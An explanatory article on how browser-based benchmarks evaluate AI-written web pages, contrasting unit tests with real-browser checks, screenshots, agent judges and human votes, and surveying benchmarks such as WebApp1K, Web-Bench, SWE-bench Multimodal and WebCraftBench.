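# Benchmarks that test web work in a browser, and the faults they find that code tests miss

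## How a web page goes from code to something a person can use

Browser-based benchmarks measure how well artificial intelligence (AI) systems do web work. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so that people can compare systems. In a browser-based benchmark, the score depends on what happens when a real browser opens a page. Some of these benchmarks give an AI system a description or picture of a page and score the page it writes. Others give it an existing page and score what it does there, such as whether it adds the right item to a to-do list. An older, better-known family of coding benchmarks runs short tests on a program's code, mostly without drawing a page.

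Web work differs from much other programming because the user interacts with a picture on a screen rather than with the code. The browser computes this picture from the code and updates it as the user clicks and types.

### From code to pixels

Most pages combine three languages. HTML describes the page's contents, such as headings, text boxes and buttons, and how they nest. CSS sets how they look, including their colours, sizes and positions. JavaScript is a programming language whose scripts run in the browser and can change the page while someone is using it. On a to-do list page, the HTML might define a text box and an empty list, the CSS might put the box above the list, and a script might add a line to the list when the user presses Enter.

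The browser turns these files into a picture in a set order, which web.dev's *Understand the critical path*, a lesson on Google's site for web developers, sets out:

1. It reads the HTML and builds the DOM (Document Object Model), a tree of the page's elements that scripts can read and change.
2. It reads the CSS and builds a matching tree of styles.
3. It runs any JavaScript that alters either tree.
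4. It combines the two into a render tree, which holds the elements to draw together with their styles.
5. It performs layout, which means working out the size and position of every element.
6. It paints, filling in the pixels of each element in memory.
7. It composites, combining the painted pieces where they overlap.
8. It puts the result on the screen.

The result is the rendered page, which the browser has laid out and drawn for someone to see and use.

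Layout is the step where the picture can most easily differ from what a reader of the code would expect. Developers rarely set every element's exact position. The browser calculates positions from the width of the window, the length of the text, the font and the size of the images, so the same code produces different pictures on a phone and on a desktop monitor. Browsers also do not normally wait for images before they first draw a page. According to web.dev, if the HTML leaves out an image's dimensions, the rest of the page can shift when the image arrives.

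### Clicks and animation

The browser repeats some or all of these steps whenever the page changes. *The Rendering Critical Path*, by wiltzius, describes this for Chromium, the open-source browser that Google Chrome is built on. After loading, a page changes when the user does something the browser itself handles, such as scrolling, or when a script alters the DOM.

When a user clicks, the browser sends the click to the topmost element under the pointer, a rule that Orvell (2025) cited in a discussion at the World Wide Web Consortium, the body that sets web standards. If a transparent panel lies over a button, the panel gets the click instead of the button, even though the user can see the button. Next, the browser runs the handler, which is JavaScript that the page's developer has attached to that element for that event. On the to-do list, the handler adds an item to the DOM. The browser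 then recalculates styles, lays the page out again where needed, paints what changed and composites a new picture.

Pressing a button also changes its style, as wiltzius notes, and the browser runs that change through the same pipeline as any other. A button with no handler can therefore look pressed when someone clicks it, and then do nothing.

Animation repeats this process many times a second. The browser shows a series of still pictures, or frames, and a script can ask it to run a function before each one. The most common rate is 60 frames a second, with 75, 120 and 144 also widely used, according to the *Window* reference page in MDN, Mozilla's documentation for web developers. At 60 frames a second, the browser has about 17 milliseconds for each frame. In bad cases a single stage of the pipeline takes tens of milliseconds, according to wiltzius, so the browser misses frames and the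 movement stutters. JavaScript, style calculation and layout also take turns on one thread, so a slow script can delay the page's response to a click.

A CSS transform shifts or resizes an element after layout, so the browser can often skip straight to compositing, which takes less work than running layout again. Because layout does not change, neighbouring elements stay where they were, and a moving element can slide over them.

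### Unit tests and the scores that benchmarks make from them

A unit test is a short program that calls one piece of code and compares the result with an expected value. Suppose the to-do list has a function that counts unfinished items. A unit test might give it three items, one of them ticked, and check that the answer is 2. The test passes or fails, usually within milliseconds, and needs no browser.

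Coding benchmarks give a model a set of tasks, each with its own such tests, and the score is the percentage of tasks on which the model's code passes. Early examples such as HumanEval mostly used self-contained problems that took a few lines to solve. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to real software projects, and its design became the standard for repository benchmarks (a repository is the full collection of a project's files).

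SWE-bench started with about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, from 12 popular Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. It kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that also changed the project's tests. At least one of those tests also had to fail before the human developer's fix and pass after it. That left 2,294 tasks. For each one, the model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and produces a patch, a set of edits to the files. The benchmark's software applies the patch, then runs fail-to-pass tests to check that it solves the problem and pass-to-pass tests to check that it has not broken anything that worked before.

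The model never receives the tests, and it gets credit only if its patch passes all of them. A patch that fails one test out of sixty scores the same as one that does not apply. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved about 45 tasks, or 1.96%.

That figure is now out of date, and so are several of the benchmark's successors. In 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, 500 problems chosen after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 of the originals. By February 2026 the best score on it was 80.9%, and OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop reporting results. Its engineers had audited 138 problems that one of its models did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one, the tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never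 mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. The models had also learned some of the solutions during training.

OpenAI then recommended a harder set, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew that recommendation too, estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Newer repository benchmarks now grade more than test results. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, scores solutions against a weighted checklist and gives zero to any that misses an essential item. Claude Opus 5.5 leads it with 45.5%.

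*SWE-bench Multimodal* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) collects 619 tasks from 17 JavaScript projects, including tools for building interfaces, maps and diagrams. Most of these tasks still rely on ordinary tests, but 69 draw the page and compare screenshots pixel by pixel.

### How a program or a model uses a browser

Checking a page as a user would requires browser automation, which means using software to operate a browser. Playwright is a widely used tool for writing scripts that open a page, type, click, drag and take screenshots. An end-to-end test is a script that takes a real browser through a user's steps and checks the outcome.

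Automated clicks vary in how closely they imitate human ones. Playwright's *Auto-waiting* page explains that, by default, the tool waits until the element is visible, has stayed still for at least two consecutive animation frames, is enabled, and is the element that would receive a click at that position. If something covers a button and stays there, the click fails with an error. Playwright's *Actions* page also describes a shortcut, for developers who do not need to test under real conditions, that sends a click event directly to the element. The shortcut would run the button's handler even if something covered the button. The default checks also count a fully transparent element as visible, although a person could not see it.

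A person judges the page by looking at it. A program commonly inspects the page through the DOM, a screenshot of the pixels at one moment, or the accessibility tree. The accessibility tree is a simplified version of the page that the browser derives from the DOM for screen readers and other assistive software. According to MDN's *Accessibility tree* entry, each object in the tree can have a name ("Read more"), a description, a role (button, list item) and a state (checked or unchecked).

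The accessibility tree is only as good as the page's code. *The Accessibility Tree*, by Boxhall, Gash and Kearney, gives the example of a plain container that a developer has styled to look like a "Give me tacos" button. Sighted users could easily use it with a mouse, but a screen reader cannot recognise it as a button.

AI models now use the same tree. Playwright has a version for them that works through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside tools. Playwright's *Snapshots* page shows what the model receives for a to-do list, which is a few lines of text, one per element, such as `checkbox "Toggle Todo" [ref=e10]`. To tick the box, the model sends back a click command with the reference `e10`. This method takes little computation, identifies the element exactly, and suits models that can read only text. By default, though, the text leaves out each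 element's position and size, so two overlapping buttons look the same as two buttons side by side.

The alternative is to send a screenshot, which requires a multimodal model, one that accepts other kinds of data besides text, usually images. The model returns coordinates. In an example from Playwright's *Vision Mode* page, a gear icon has no name in the accessibility tree, so the model finds it in the screenshot and clicks at about (850, 45), which opens the settings panel. Drawing programs, maps and charts often need this method, because the browser may hold the whole drawing as a single element with nothing inside it for the tree to list. Playwright recommends the text snapshot for ordinary pages because coordinates are approximate and break when the layout changes.

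### Writing a page and operating one

Benchmarks use this machinery to test two jobs. In the first, a coding agent (an AI model that writes, runs and revises code with tools) produces a page, and the benchmark scores that page. The input may be a written specification or visual material. *WebCompass* (Lei, Che and colleagues, 2026), for example, gives models text, screenshots or a screen recording and asks them to build a new site, edit an existing one or repair a faulty one.

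In the other job, a browser agent has to get something done on a page that somebody else built. A browser agent is an AI model that operates web pages by clicking, typing and scrolling. In a small demonstration from Playwright, the model opens a to-do list, types "Buy groceries", and gets back a new snapshot that contains the item and the line "1 item left". Benchmarks for this job score what the agent does with a page that is supposed to work.

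If a date picker ends up on the wrong day, a benchmark that tests writing web pages counts the failure against the page, while one that tests operating them counts it against the agent. Some benchmarks combine the two by sending a browser agent to try out a page that a coding agent has written, so an error in the verdict can come from either agent.

Developers who work with coding agents regularly find faults in the pages the agents write. *How to Make Your Coding Agent Check Its Work in the Browser* (Ogbemudia, 2026) lists some that remained after the agent's automatic checks had all passed: a control that overlapped another element, a filter that left old data on the page, and a pop-up window that opened but did not fit on the screen.

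Faults like these fall into three groups. In a control failure, a button, field or other control is missing, does nothing, does the wrong thing, or leaves other parts of the page out of date. In a layout failure, an element is in the wrong place or the wrong size, overlaps another, has content cut off at an edge, or is unreadable. In a motion failure, an element moves along the wrong path, does not move at all, or moves, appears or changes at the wrong speed or time.

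## What a unit test can and cannot establish about a page

A unit test can confirm that a function returns the right number. Whether that number then appears on the screen, in a place where someone can read it, is a separate question. People who build browser-based benchmarks argue from this to a claim about scores:

1. A unit test checks either a value that some code returns or a simulated DOM, which is a tree of page elements that a program builds without drawing anything.
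2. Some faults exist only once a browser has laid out and painted the page, received real input, or let time pass.
3. A page can therefore have such faults and pass every unit test, so a benchmark that relies on unit tests can give it full marks.

Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development*, say that unit tests and static analysis, which examines code without running it, cannot verify a web application on their own. Lei and colleagues built WebCompass for a similar reason. They say unit-test pass rates are a poor measure of how a page looks, responds to a user and adapts to different screens.

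The usual simulated DOM for JavaScript tests is jsdom, a program that builds elements from HTML, runs scripts and delivers events such as clicks. A test can use it to press a button and check that a new line of text has been added to the tree. According to jsdom's documentation, however, layout is outside the project's scope, and many layout-related properties return zero. A layout test can therefore pass on a broken page. For example, a test that checks whether the right edge of a price lies inside the window will compare 0 with 1,024, the default window width, and pass for any page.

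The second premise follows from how browsers work. An element has no position until the browser lays out the page, a click goes to whichever element is on top where the user clicks, and movement shows only across a series of frames.

The conclusion is only that an undeserved pass can happen, and experiments are needed to measure how often it does. Lei and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. They analysed more than 200 submissions posted to V0, an AI tool for building web pages, together with related bug reports, and listed 11 common types of fault. Seven of the 11 concern visual layout, including elements that cover one another and content that runs out of its container. Because this is a count of types, it does not show how many pages with such faults would have passed a set of unit tests.

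### A cart drawer with three faults

Suppose a shopping site has a cart drawer, a panel that slides in from the right when the shopper presses the cart icon. It lists the items, each with a Remove button, and shows the total at the bottom. Testers can compare methods of testing by planting known faults in a page, which is called defect injection, and this drawer has three planted faults.

The first is an invisible layer. While the items load, the page covers the list with a layer that shows a spinner. When they arrive, a script sets the layer's opacity to 0 but never removes it. The shopper can see the Remove buttons, but the layer still covers them and receives every click.

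A layout fault cuts off the total on a phone 360 pixels wide. The drawer fills the screen, with a 16-pixel margin on each side. The developer has forbidden line breaks in the total line, which needs 376 pixels. The line therefore ends 392 pixels from the left edge of the screen, 32 pixels too far. A total of £1,249.00 loses roughly its last four characters, so the shopper sees only £1,24.

The drawer should also take 300 milliseconds to slide into place, but it appears in its final position in the next frame. This happens because the stylesheet animates changes to the drawer's `right` property, while the script moves the drawer by changing `transform`.

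Now suppose the developer has written three unit tests. One opens the drawer and checks that its state is "open". Another sends a click to Remove and checks that the item has left the DOM. The last gives the pricing function a list of items and checks that it returns £1,249.00. All three pass, because the state, the handler and the arithmetic are all correct. Other ways of testing the same drawer do better:

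| Fault | Unit test in a simulated DOM | Click sent straight to the element | Real mouse click in a browser | One screenshot | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible layer over Remove | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed | Caught if someone clicks Remove |
| Total runs off a phone screen | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught at phone width | Caught at phone width |
| Drawer jumps instead of sliding | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught with enough frames |

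Even in a real browser, a script that sends its click event directly to the Remove button won't detect an invisible layer covering the button, because the item still disappears. Playwright's default click targets a position on the screen, so the layer blocks it and the click fails with an error.

The same mouse click does not involve the total, so it cannot test it. It also cannot detect the jump, because Playwright waits for a moving button to stop before clicking it, and a button in a drawer that jumps stops almost immediately.

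A screenshot at phone width shows the cut-off price, but one at desktop width shows a drawer that looks correct. Neither shows a transparent layer. A screenshot also cannot show the jump, because the drawer ends up in the right place. By default, Playwright's built-in screenshot comparison fast-forwards animations to their end before it takes the picture, so the correct drawer and the faulty one produce identical images.

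A recording can catch all three faults if it shows a phone-sized screen and somebody opens the drawer and presses Remove. The frame rate also has to be high enough. The slide should fill about 18 frames at 60 frames a second, but a recording that keeps one frame a second would probably miss it. A person or model then has to watch the recording and notice the faults.

### Measuring the page instead of looking at it

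It would be easy to conclude from the table that only a person or a model with vision can test a page properly. That would be a mistake, because browser tests are code too, and a script in a real browser can catch all three faults without taking a picture:

- It can ask the browser which element lies at the centre of the Remove button. The answer is the loading layer.
- It can read the position of the total's right edge and compare it with the width of the screen, 392 against 360.
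- It can record the drawer's horizontal position in every frame. A slide produces a series of values between 360 and 0, whereas the faulty drawer goes from one to the other in a single step.

Each of these checks takes a few lines of ordinary test code and gives a yes-or-no answer. Finding these faults therefore depends on whether the page is rendered or only simulated, not on whether the test uses text or vision.

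Hong and colleagues similarly distinguish inspection that needs a developer's expertise, such as code review, from testing that any user could do with a mouse and a screen, and they place Playwright scripts in between. They chose the middle approach for their own testing agents because, they argue, code review gives no visual feedback, while a model that relies on the screen alone is limited by how well it can locate things there and cannot use the browser's developer tools.

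A measurement can only find a fault that somebody thought to check for. A developer who knew to check for a layer over the Remove button would probably have removed that layer. The problem is worse for benchmarks that grade newly written pages, because people write the tests before the pages exist. Hong and colleagues point out that AI-written pages often have features that no prepared checklist anticipated.

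Some measurements also need interpretation. A script can find that two elements overlap, but a badge showing the number of items is supposed to overlap the cart icon. Visual regression testing compares a new screenshot with an approved one, so developers don't have to write each measurement. But it needs an approved screenshot, and a page that a model has just designed from a written description has none.

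### Faults that no picture shows

One objection to visual checks is that they miss some of the most serious faults. Ogbemudia mentions a save that looks fine until the user refreshes the page. The cart could have the same fault. If Remove deletes the item from the screen but never sends the change to the server, screenshots from before and after the click look right, but the item comes back on the next visit. A button that places an order twice may also look the same as one that places it once.

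Code tests are good at checking which requests a page sends. A developer can replace the server with a mock, which records each request and returns a fixed reply, and then check that pressing Remove sent exactly one request. An end-to-end test can also catch a deletion that was not saved, by reloading the page, but only if its author included that step.

Screenshots are even worse at showing security faults. If the server returns any customer's cart to anyone who requests it by number, every page still looks perfect. A short test that requests another customer's cart and checks that the server refuses would find the problem.

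Code tests also take less work to prepare than tests that need a browser. Cui (2024) explains in *WebApp1K* that people who train models work under pressure on basic Linux machines, and that anything more elaborate makes them less likely to adopt a benchmark. Yang and colleagues spent an average of ten hours setting up each project for SWE-bench Multimodal, and could install the software and run the tests for only 679 of 1,478 candidate tasks. They then ran the tests for each task ten times and discarded those that passed on some runs and failed on others, which left 643 tasks. Drawing pages is not the only cause of such instability, since researchers had also found it in the original SWE-bench.

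A benchmark designer therefore has a real choice to make. Three benchmarks near this border have chosen differently.

### WebApp1K: unit tests as the whole specification

WebApp1K tests whether a model can write a small web application in React, a JavaScript framework for building interfaces. Developers normally run tests of this kind in jsdom. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks, one for each of 50 user journeys in 20 kinds of application, such as blogs, online shops and pet-care records. Cui chose the applications and their features, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o draft the journeys and turn each into two tests, one where the action succeeds and one where it fails. The model under evaluation receives those two tests and an instruction to write code that passes them, with no other description of the page.

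In one task, a reader adds a comment to a blog post. The test sets up a mock server, enters "Great post!" in the box with the placeholder "Add a comment", and sends a click straight to the element labelled "Submit". It then checks that the page sent exactly one request and that the words "Comment added successfully" are in the document. In the companion test, the server returns an error and the page has to include "Failed to add comment".

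These tests would catch a cart button that never contacted the server. They would miss all three of the drawer's planted faults, because the click is not made at a screen position and no element has a size. Cui prints a GPT-4o solution that passes both tests but is an unstyled form.

In 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 88.1% of the tasks on its first attempt and GPT-4o passed 87.0%, and Cui already considered the strongest models to have saturated the benchmark. *Tests as Prompt* (Cui, 2025) extended the evaluation to 19 models, whose scores ranged from 6.8% for Llama 3 8B to 95.2% for OpenAI's o1-preview.

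A harder version merges two tasks into one, so that a single page has to pass four tests. The best score fell to 75%, by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and o1-preview scored 65.2%. In one merged task, o1-preview omitted the code to handle a server error, although it had solved both halves separately. These models date from 2024 or early 2025. A score of 95.2% on the single-feature version left little room to separate stronger models.

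The 2025 paper also shows that unit tests can fail code that works. Cui found that many of the weaker models' failures came from using functions from an older version of React, choosing different wording from the tests, or importing a module that the test setup lacked. Cui argued that such errors don't show that the code is broken, and adjusted the tests to accept them, changing one statement at a time and leaving the structure alone. Llama 3.1 405B's score then rose from 30.2% to 88.5%, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 10.3% to 79.0%.

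If the tests are a contract, as Cui thinks they should be for mature software, a model that ignores the required wording has failed. If they are meant to measure whether a visitor could add a comment, the original scores are far too low. But adjusting a test to fit the code could hide some real mistakes, so the adjusted scores are probably somewhat too high.

Hidden tests also reject good solutions from stronger models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the model's results on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks whose hidden tests often assume one particular solution. Some of the model's failed solutions were as good as the expected one or more rigorous, for instance because they checked their inputs and raised errors.

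### Web-Bench: a real browser, with code as the judge

*Web-Bench* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) runs its tests in a real browser and uses code to judge the results. The benchmark, from the Chinese technology company ByteDance, has 50 projects, including games, charts, drawing boards and data tables. Engineers with 5 to 10 years of experience designed them, and a senior engineer would need 4 to 8 hours to complete one.

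Each project consists of 20 tasks in a fixed order, and each task builds on the code from the one before. After each task, Playwright runs an average of 3.6 end-to-end tests. If the model's code fails, the model receives the error message and tries again. If it fails a second time, the evaluation of that project stops. The main score, pass@1, is the share of the 20 tasks that the model completes before its first failure. A model that first fails on task 6 scores 25%, even if it could have completed most of the later tasks.

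The best result in April 2025 was 25.1%, by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on. Xu and colleagues took this as a sign that their benchmark was harder than SWE-bench Verified, on which the best system had then reached 65.4%. The two numbers are not really comparable, because in SWE-bench a failure on one task has no effect on the others.

A model can score low on a chain of 20 tasks even if it is likely to pass each one. Suppose it has the same probability *p* of passing each task on the first attempt. The expected number of tasks it completes before its first failure is *p* + *p*² + … + *p*²⁰. With *p* = 0.84 the sum is about 5, or 25% of 20, which is about what Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored.

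A normal Playwright click in such a test would expose the layer over the Remove button. The cut-off total and the missing slide would show up only if the test included a measurement for them. Web-Bench did check each project for ambiguous descriptions and for tests that were too loose or too strict. Web-Bench's published scores predate several generations of coding models, so they provide little evidence of what current models can do.

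### SWE-bench Multimodal: real projects, with some pixel comparison

SWE-bench Multimodal uses repairs that developers made to real JavaScript projects, and every task has an image or video in its description or its tests. Yang and colleagues report that human annotators judged the images necessary for solving 83.5% of the tasks that came with them.

The verdicts rely on pictures much less than the problems do, since only 69 tasks, about 11% of the total, compare screenshots. The paper justifies these comparisons by arguing that functional unit tests cannot detect some visual differences. The median task has one test that must change from failing to passing and five that must keep passing. So the verdict on a visual problem usually depends on whether the project's developers found a property that a program could check.

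Pixel comparison avoids that difficulty because it needs no list of properties, but it requires a correct picture to compare with. In repair tasks, the original developer's fix can supply that picture. Pixel comparison also covers only the moment of the screenshot, so a drawer that jumped into the right place instead of sliding would pass.

In 2024 the best system, SWE-agent, solved 12% of the tasks and the next best solved 6%. Poor vision only partly explained these low scores. Several leading agents of the time depended on tools for analysing Python code, and one of them, Agentless, solved none of the development tasks until the researchers wrote a JavaScript parser for it.

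Scores have risen a lot since then. In September 2026, Anthropic reported 59.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 54.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, each averaged over five trials. The comparison with 2024 is approximate because the official SWE-bench leaderboard now lists 480 Multimodal tasks, and the original paper's test set had 517.

The benchmark is still much harder for these models than related text-based benchmarks. Fable 5.1 scored 89.1% on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages, and 81.2% on SWE-bench Pro. The visual problems may explain the gap, but so may tests that reject valid fixes. OpenAI found that flaw in many of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it audited.

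## How benchmarks judge a rendered page

After opening a page and clicking on it, a benchmark needs a way to decide whether what happened was right. Software testers call this the oracle. For the to-do list, the oracle could be a line of code that checks for the text "1 item left", a model that looks at a screenshot, or a person who tries the list out.

Pixel comparison suits repairs and copies of a given design, because a correct page already exists. A request such as "build a simple chess game" has many good answers, so benchmarks that start from such requests use other methods. The main ones are scripts that the benchmark's designers write in advance, a model that scores screenshots, an agent judge (a browser agent that tries out the page and scores it), and people who vote between two pages. All of these methods sometimes fail a page that works or pass one that doesn't.

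### Scripts written in advance

*FrontendBench* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 148 requests with a test script. The requests range from static pages to small games, and the scripts operate the page through Puppeteer, a browser automation tool similar to Playwright. A page scores 1 if it passes every test for its request and 0 otherwise.

The requests give the model names for the important page elements so that a test script can find them. One request asks for a page of financial products with a drop-down menu that filters them by category. The script finds the menu by its identifier, `category-select-id`, selects "fund", and counts the elements of the class `product-card`. There should be eight when the page opens and two after the selection.

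These tests could pass a faulty page or fail a correct one. The request specifies two to four columns of cards on a desktop and one on a phone, but none of the five tests checks the columns, so a page with an unreadable phone layout would pass. The count also includes cards that are in the DOM but not on the screen, so a page that hid the six other cards instead of deleting them would look right to a user but fail.

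To check the scripts, Zhu and colleagues had people with software experience score the same pages 0 or 1. Across four models, the scripts' verdicts matched people's 90.54% of the time. Agreement was lowest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the scripts passed 70.27% of the pages and people passed 79.73%. The verdicts differed on 18 of its 148 pages, so the scripts must have failed 16 pages that people accepted and passed 2 that people rejected. For OpenAI's o3-mini, the verdicts differed on 11 pages, but the pass rates were almost equal, at 83.11% and 83.78%, because errors in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. Such errors do little harm to a ranking of models, but they still matter to a developer who wants to know whether a particular page works.

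The 90.54% is probably somewhat high for new models, because the researchers had revised the requests and tests over several rounds until the scripts and the people largely agreed.

HTMLBench, the benchmark in *HTMLCure* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), has 400 prompts and 6,000 test cases, and 338 of the prompts ask for something interactive. The tests click on visible text, press keys, resize the window, and check whether the screen or the page's contents changed. They are meant to work whatever code is behind the page, so they must not depend on class names, variable names or a particular framework.

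For an interactive page, the test cases are worth 55 points out of 100. Another 10 points depend on whether the page renders without errors, 10 on general probes of its controls, and 5 on the code. A vision model awards the remaining 20 points for visual design in two calls. The first describes the screenshots, and the second gives a score based only on that description and some measurements.

HTMLBench scores are low and close together. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 39.8% of the test cases, and Qwen3.5-4B, a far smaller model, passed 35.4%. Wu and colleagues also ran both models on MiniAppBench, a set of small interactive applications scored by an agent judge, where Claude averaged 86.3 and Qwen 48.2. The models are 38 points apart on MiniAppBench but only 4 apart on HTMLBench, which suggests that many HTMLBench failures come from the tests and not the pages. Someone who writes a test before the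 page exists has to guess what its buttons will say and how its game will start. Every existing model in the comparison, large or small, earned between 0.9 and 1.4 of the 10 points for interactivity, which is also suspicious. Wu and colleagues do not conclude that the tests cause many of the failures, though they accept that browser probes cannot cover every possible interaction.

### Screenshots scored by a model

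A model that judges screenshots doesn't need to know the names of the page's elements. *ArtifactsBench* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach for 1,825 tasks, including games, simulations and management tools. Its software opens each page in a 1,024 by 768 pixel window, carries out a scripted interaction, and takes a screenshot before, during and after the interaction. A multimodal model then receives the screenshots, the request, the page's code and a ten-item checklist for that task, and scores each item out of ten.

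The three screenshots do not show anything that happens between them or in a part of the page that the interaction never reaches. They also would not show the cart drawer's cut-off total, because the window is much wider than a phone. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that screenshots at fixed moments may not fully capture multi-step tasks or the physics of a game.

The researchers compared the judge with experienced front-end engineers on 280 tasks, each with pages from six models. Each task gave 15 pairs of pages, about 4,200 in total, and the researchers counted how often the judge and the engineers ranked a pair in the same order. Guessing would give about 50% agreement. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the engineers on 87.10% of pairs when it had one screenshot and 90.95% when it had three. Screenshots did not help a weaker judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which agreed on 72.41% of pairs with none and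 71.34% with three.

In another comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the engineers on 79.06% of pairs when it saw only the code and on 74.94% when it saw only the pictures. The judge therefore gets a lot of its information from reading code, which is a text-only check. If the invisible layer still covers the Remove button, the code for removing an item is there and the screenshots look normal, so a judge could easily give the page full marks.

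*WebWorld* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a training experiment that shows the risk of having a model judge a page by its appearance. An AI system proposed repairs to faulty pages, and the researchers trained small models on the repairs that passed a check. When the check involved re-running the page in a browser to confirm that the repair worked and broke nothing else, the trained model passed 40.6% of HTMLBench's test cases, compared with 34.1% for a model trained on unrepaired pages.

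When a vision model alone decided which repairs to keep, the total HTMLBench score rose by 3.5 points, compared with 4.8 for the full check. But the pass rate on the test cases was no higher than with the unrepaired pages. With the model's criticisms but no confirmation step, the total rose by only 0.4 points. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smallest differences may be noise.

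### An agent with a checklist

An agent judge can use the page instead of looking at a few screenshots of it. *WebGen-Bench* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) contains 101 requests of the kind a person with no programming background might make, and 647 test cases for them. Each test case describes an operation and its expected result in ordinary language. GPT-4o drafted the test cases, and two doctoral students reviewed and corrected them.

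A browser agent called WebVoyager opens the finished site, carries out the operation and answers YES, NO or PARTIAL. If it runs out of steps, the software makes it give a final answer. GPT-4o separately grades the site's appearance from 1 to 5.

Lu and colleagues estimated that human testers would need at least a minute per test case. One run through all 647 would take 10.8 hours and cost $377.80, and a developer comparing versions of a system would need many runs.

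In May 2025 the best combination of existing model and software, which used DeepSeek-R1, passed 27.8% of the test cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet received the highest grade for appearance, 3.0 out of 5. Those scores are now old, but researchers still use the benchmark. *WebGen-R1* (2026), for example, compares 15 models on it.

*Asuka-Bench* (2026) describes this method as more flexible and closer to human evaluation than tests in Puppeteer. An instruction such as "show only the funds" applies whether the page uses a menu, a row of buttons or a search box, and whether it hides the other products or deletes them.

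Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) point out in *WebCraftBench* that when a check fails, the score does not show whether the page lacks the feature or the agent failed to find or operate it. They also argue that a checklist limits what the agent tests. If a page crashes when someone presses a button that no test case mentions, the crash may not affect the score. The same objection applies to WebCompass, which also uses a checklist, and to WebRISE, which gives its agent a contract to verify.

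*I-WebGenBench* (2026) needs less guidance because part of its evaluation applies standard actions to every control it finds and records whether the DOM changes. This can detect a dead button but cannot confirm that a button does the right thing, because a filter that shows the wrong products also changes the DOM.

### Votes between two pages

People can judge a page without a specification, and benchmark designers often treat their votes as the standard other oracles should match. The best-known source of these votes is Code Arena. LMArena, now called Arena, launched it on 12 November 2025, according to TestingCatalog's *LMArena launches Code Arena for full cycle AI model evaluation*. It replaced an earlier version, WebDev Arena, which opened in December 2024.

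A user types a request, two models each build a page, and the user tries both and votes for the better one. LMArena's *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here* lists what voters should consider, including whether the page works, how easy it is to use, how closely it matches the request, and its design.

A statistical model then turns the votes into ratings. For WebDev Arena, Arena used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength. If two models have strengths *a* and *b*, the first should win a fraction *a* / (*a* + *b*) of their contests. The method finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, so two models' ratings can be compared even if voters have rarely judged them against each other.

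On 4 December 2026 the leaderboard had 218,358 votes on 165 models. Arena (2026) rated GPT-6.2 Astra first at 1,854, ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol at 1,836 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 1,772. If the ratings use the common scale on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, Astra should win only about 53% of votes against Sol and 62% against Opus 5.5.

A vote is a single overall choice, so a developer can't tell from it whether the losing page had a broken button or an ugly colour. It also reflects only what the voter happened to try. Small changes to the voting site can shift how people vote, but LMArena says it measures these effects and compensates for them before updating the leaderboard.

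### WebCraftBench: explore first, score afterwards

Liu and colleagues, a team led from Tencent, published WebCraftBench in September 2026. It separates two jobs that WebGen-Bench's agent does at the same time, trying out a page and judging it. The exploring agent therefore does not know what the page will be judged on.

The benchmark has 369 real requests from an internal copy of Code Arena. Half of them are no longer than 105 characters, and annotators rated 63.4% as not fully specified. Each request is scored against its own list of criteria, and the lists contain 5,088 criteria in total. Three models drafted the criteria, and human experts checked them.

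To measure code coverage, a tool instruments the page by adding a counter to every JavaScript statement, which goes up whenever the statement runs. Code coverage is the share of statements that have run at least once. The tool failed on 7 of 6,273 applications, and those stayed in the benchmark without coverage data.

**Exploring.** An AI agent operates the page as a software tester would. It reads a simplified DOM but never receives the source code or the criteria. If three interactions in a row produce no new coverage, another model reads the code that has not run and suggests in plain language what to try next. On a shopping page, for example, it might suggest entering an expired discount voucher because the code for rejecting one has never run. The agent stops when it decides it has finished or after 100 steps.

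Liu and colleagues tested these suggestions on 360 applications that Claude Opus 5 had written. Median function coverage rose from 91.9% to 94.3%, and the number of applications with less than 90% coverage fell from 139 to 99. The number below 70% fell only from 17 to 15. Most of those had faults, such as an error on the opening page, that blocked the agent and would have blocked a human user too.

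Coverage reveals control failures better than layout failures. In the cart drawer, a normal click would never reach the Remove button, so the coverage report would list its handler as not run. The report would not reveal the cut-off total, because the fault is in the CSS and all the JavaScript behind the total would run normally.

**Merging equivalent pages.** A long exploration produces hundreds of nearly identical snapshots, too many for a model to read. The software removes scripts, styles and attributes that tend to change, and replaces clock times with a fixed placeholder. If two snapshots are then identical, they count as one state. The states form a graph, linked by the agent's actions. Opening and closing a menu five times adds two states to the graph instead of ten. Merged snapshots may look different on screen, but their screenshots remain available for scoring.

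**Scoring.** Each application gets separate scores for visual aesthetics, usability and requirement alignment (how fully it does what the user asked for). The aesthetics score is based on up to five varied screenshots, and the usability score is based on the record of the exploration and the graph.

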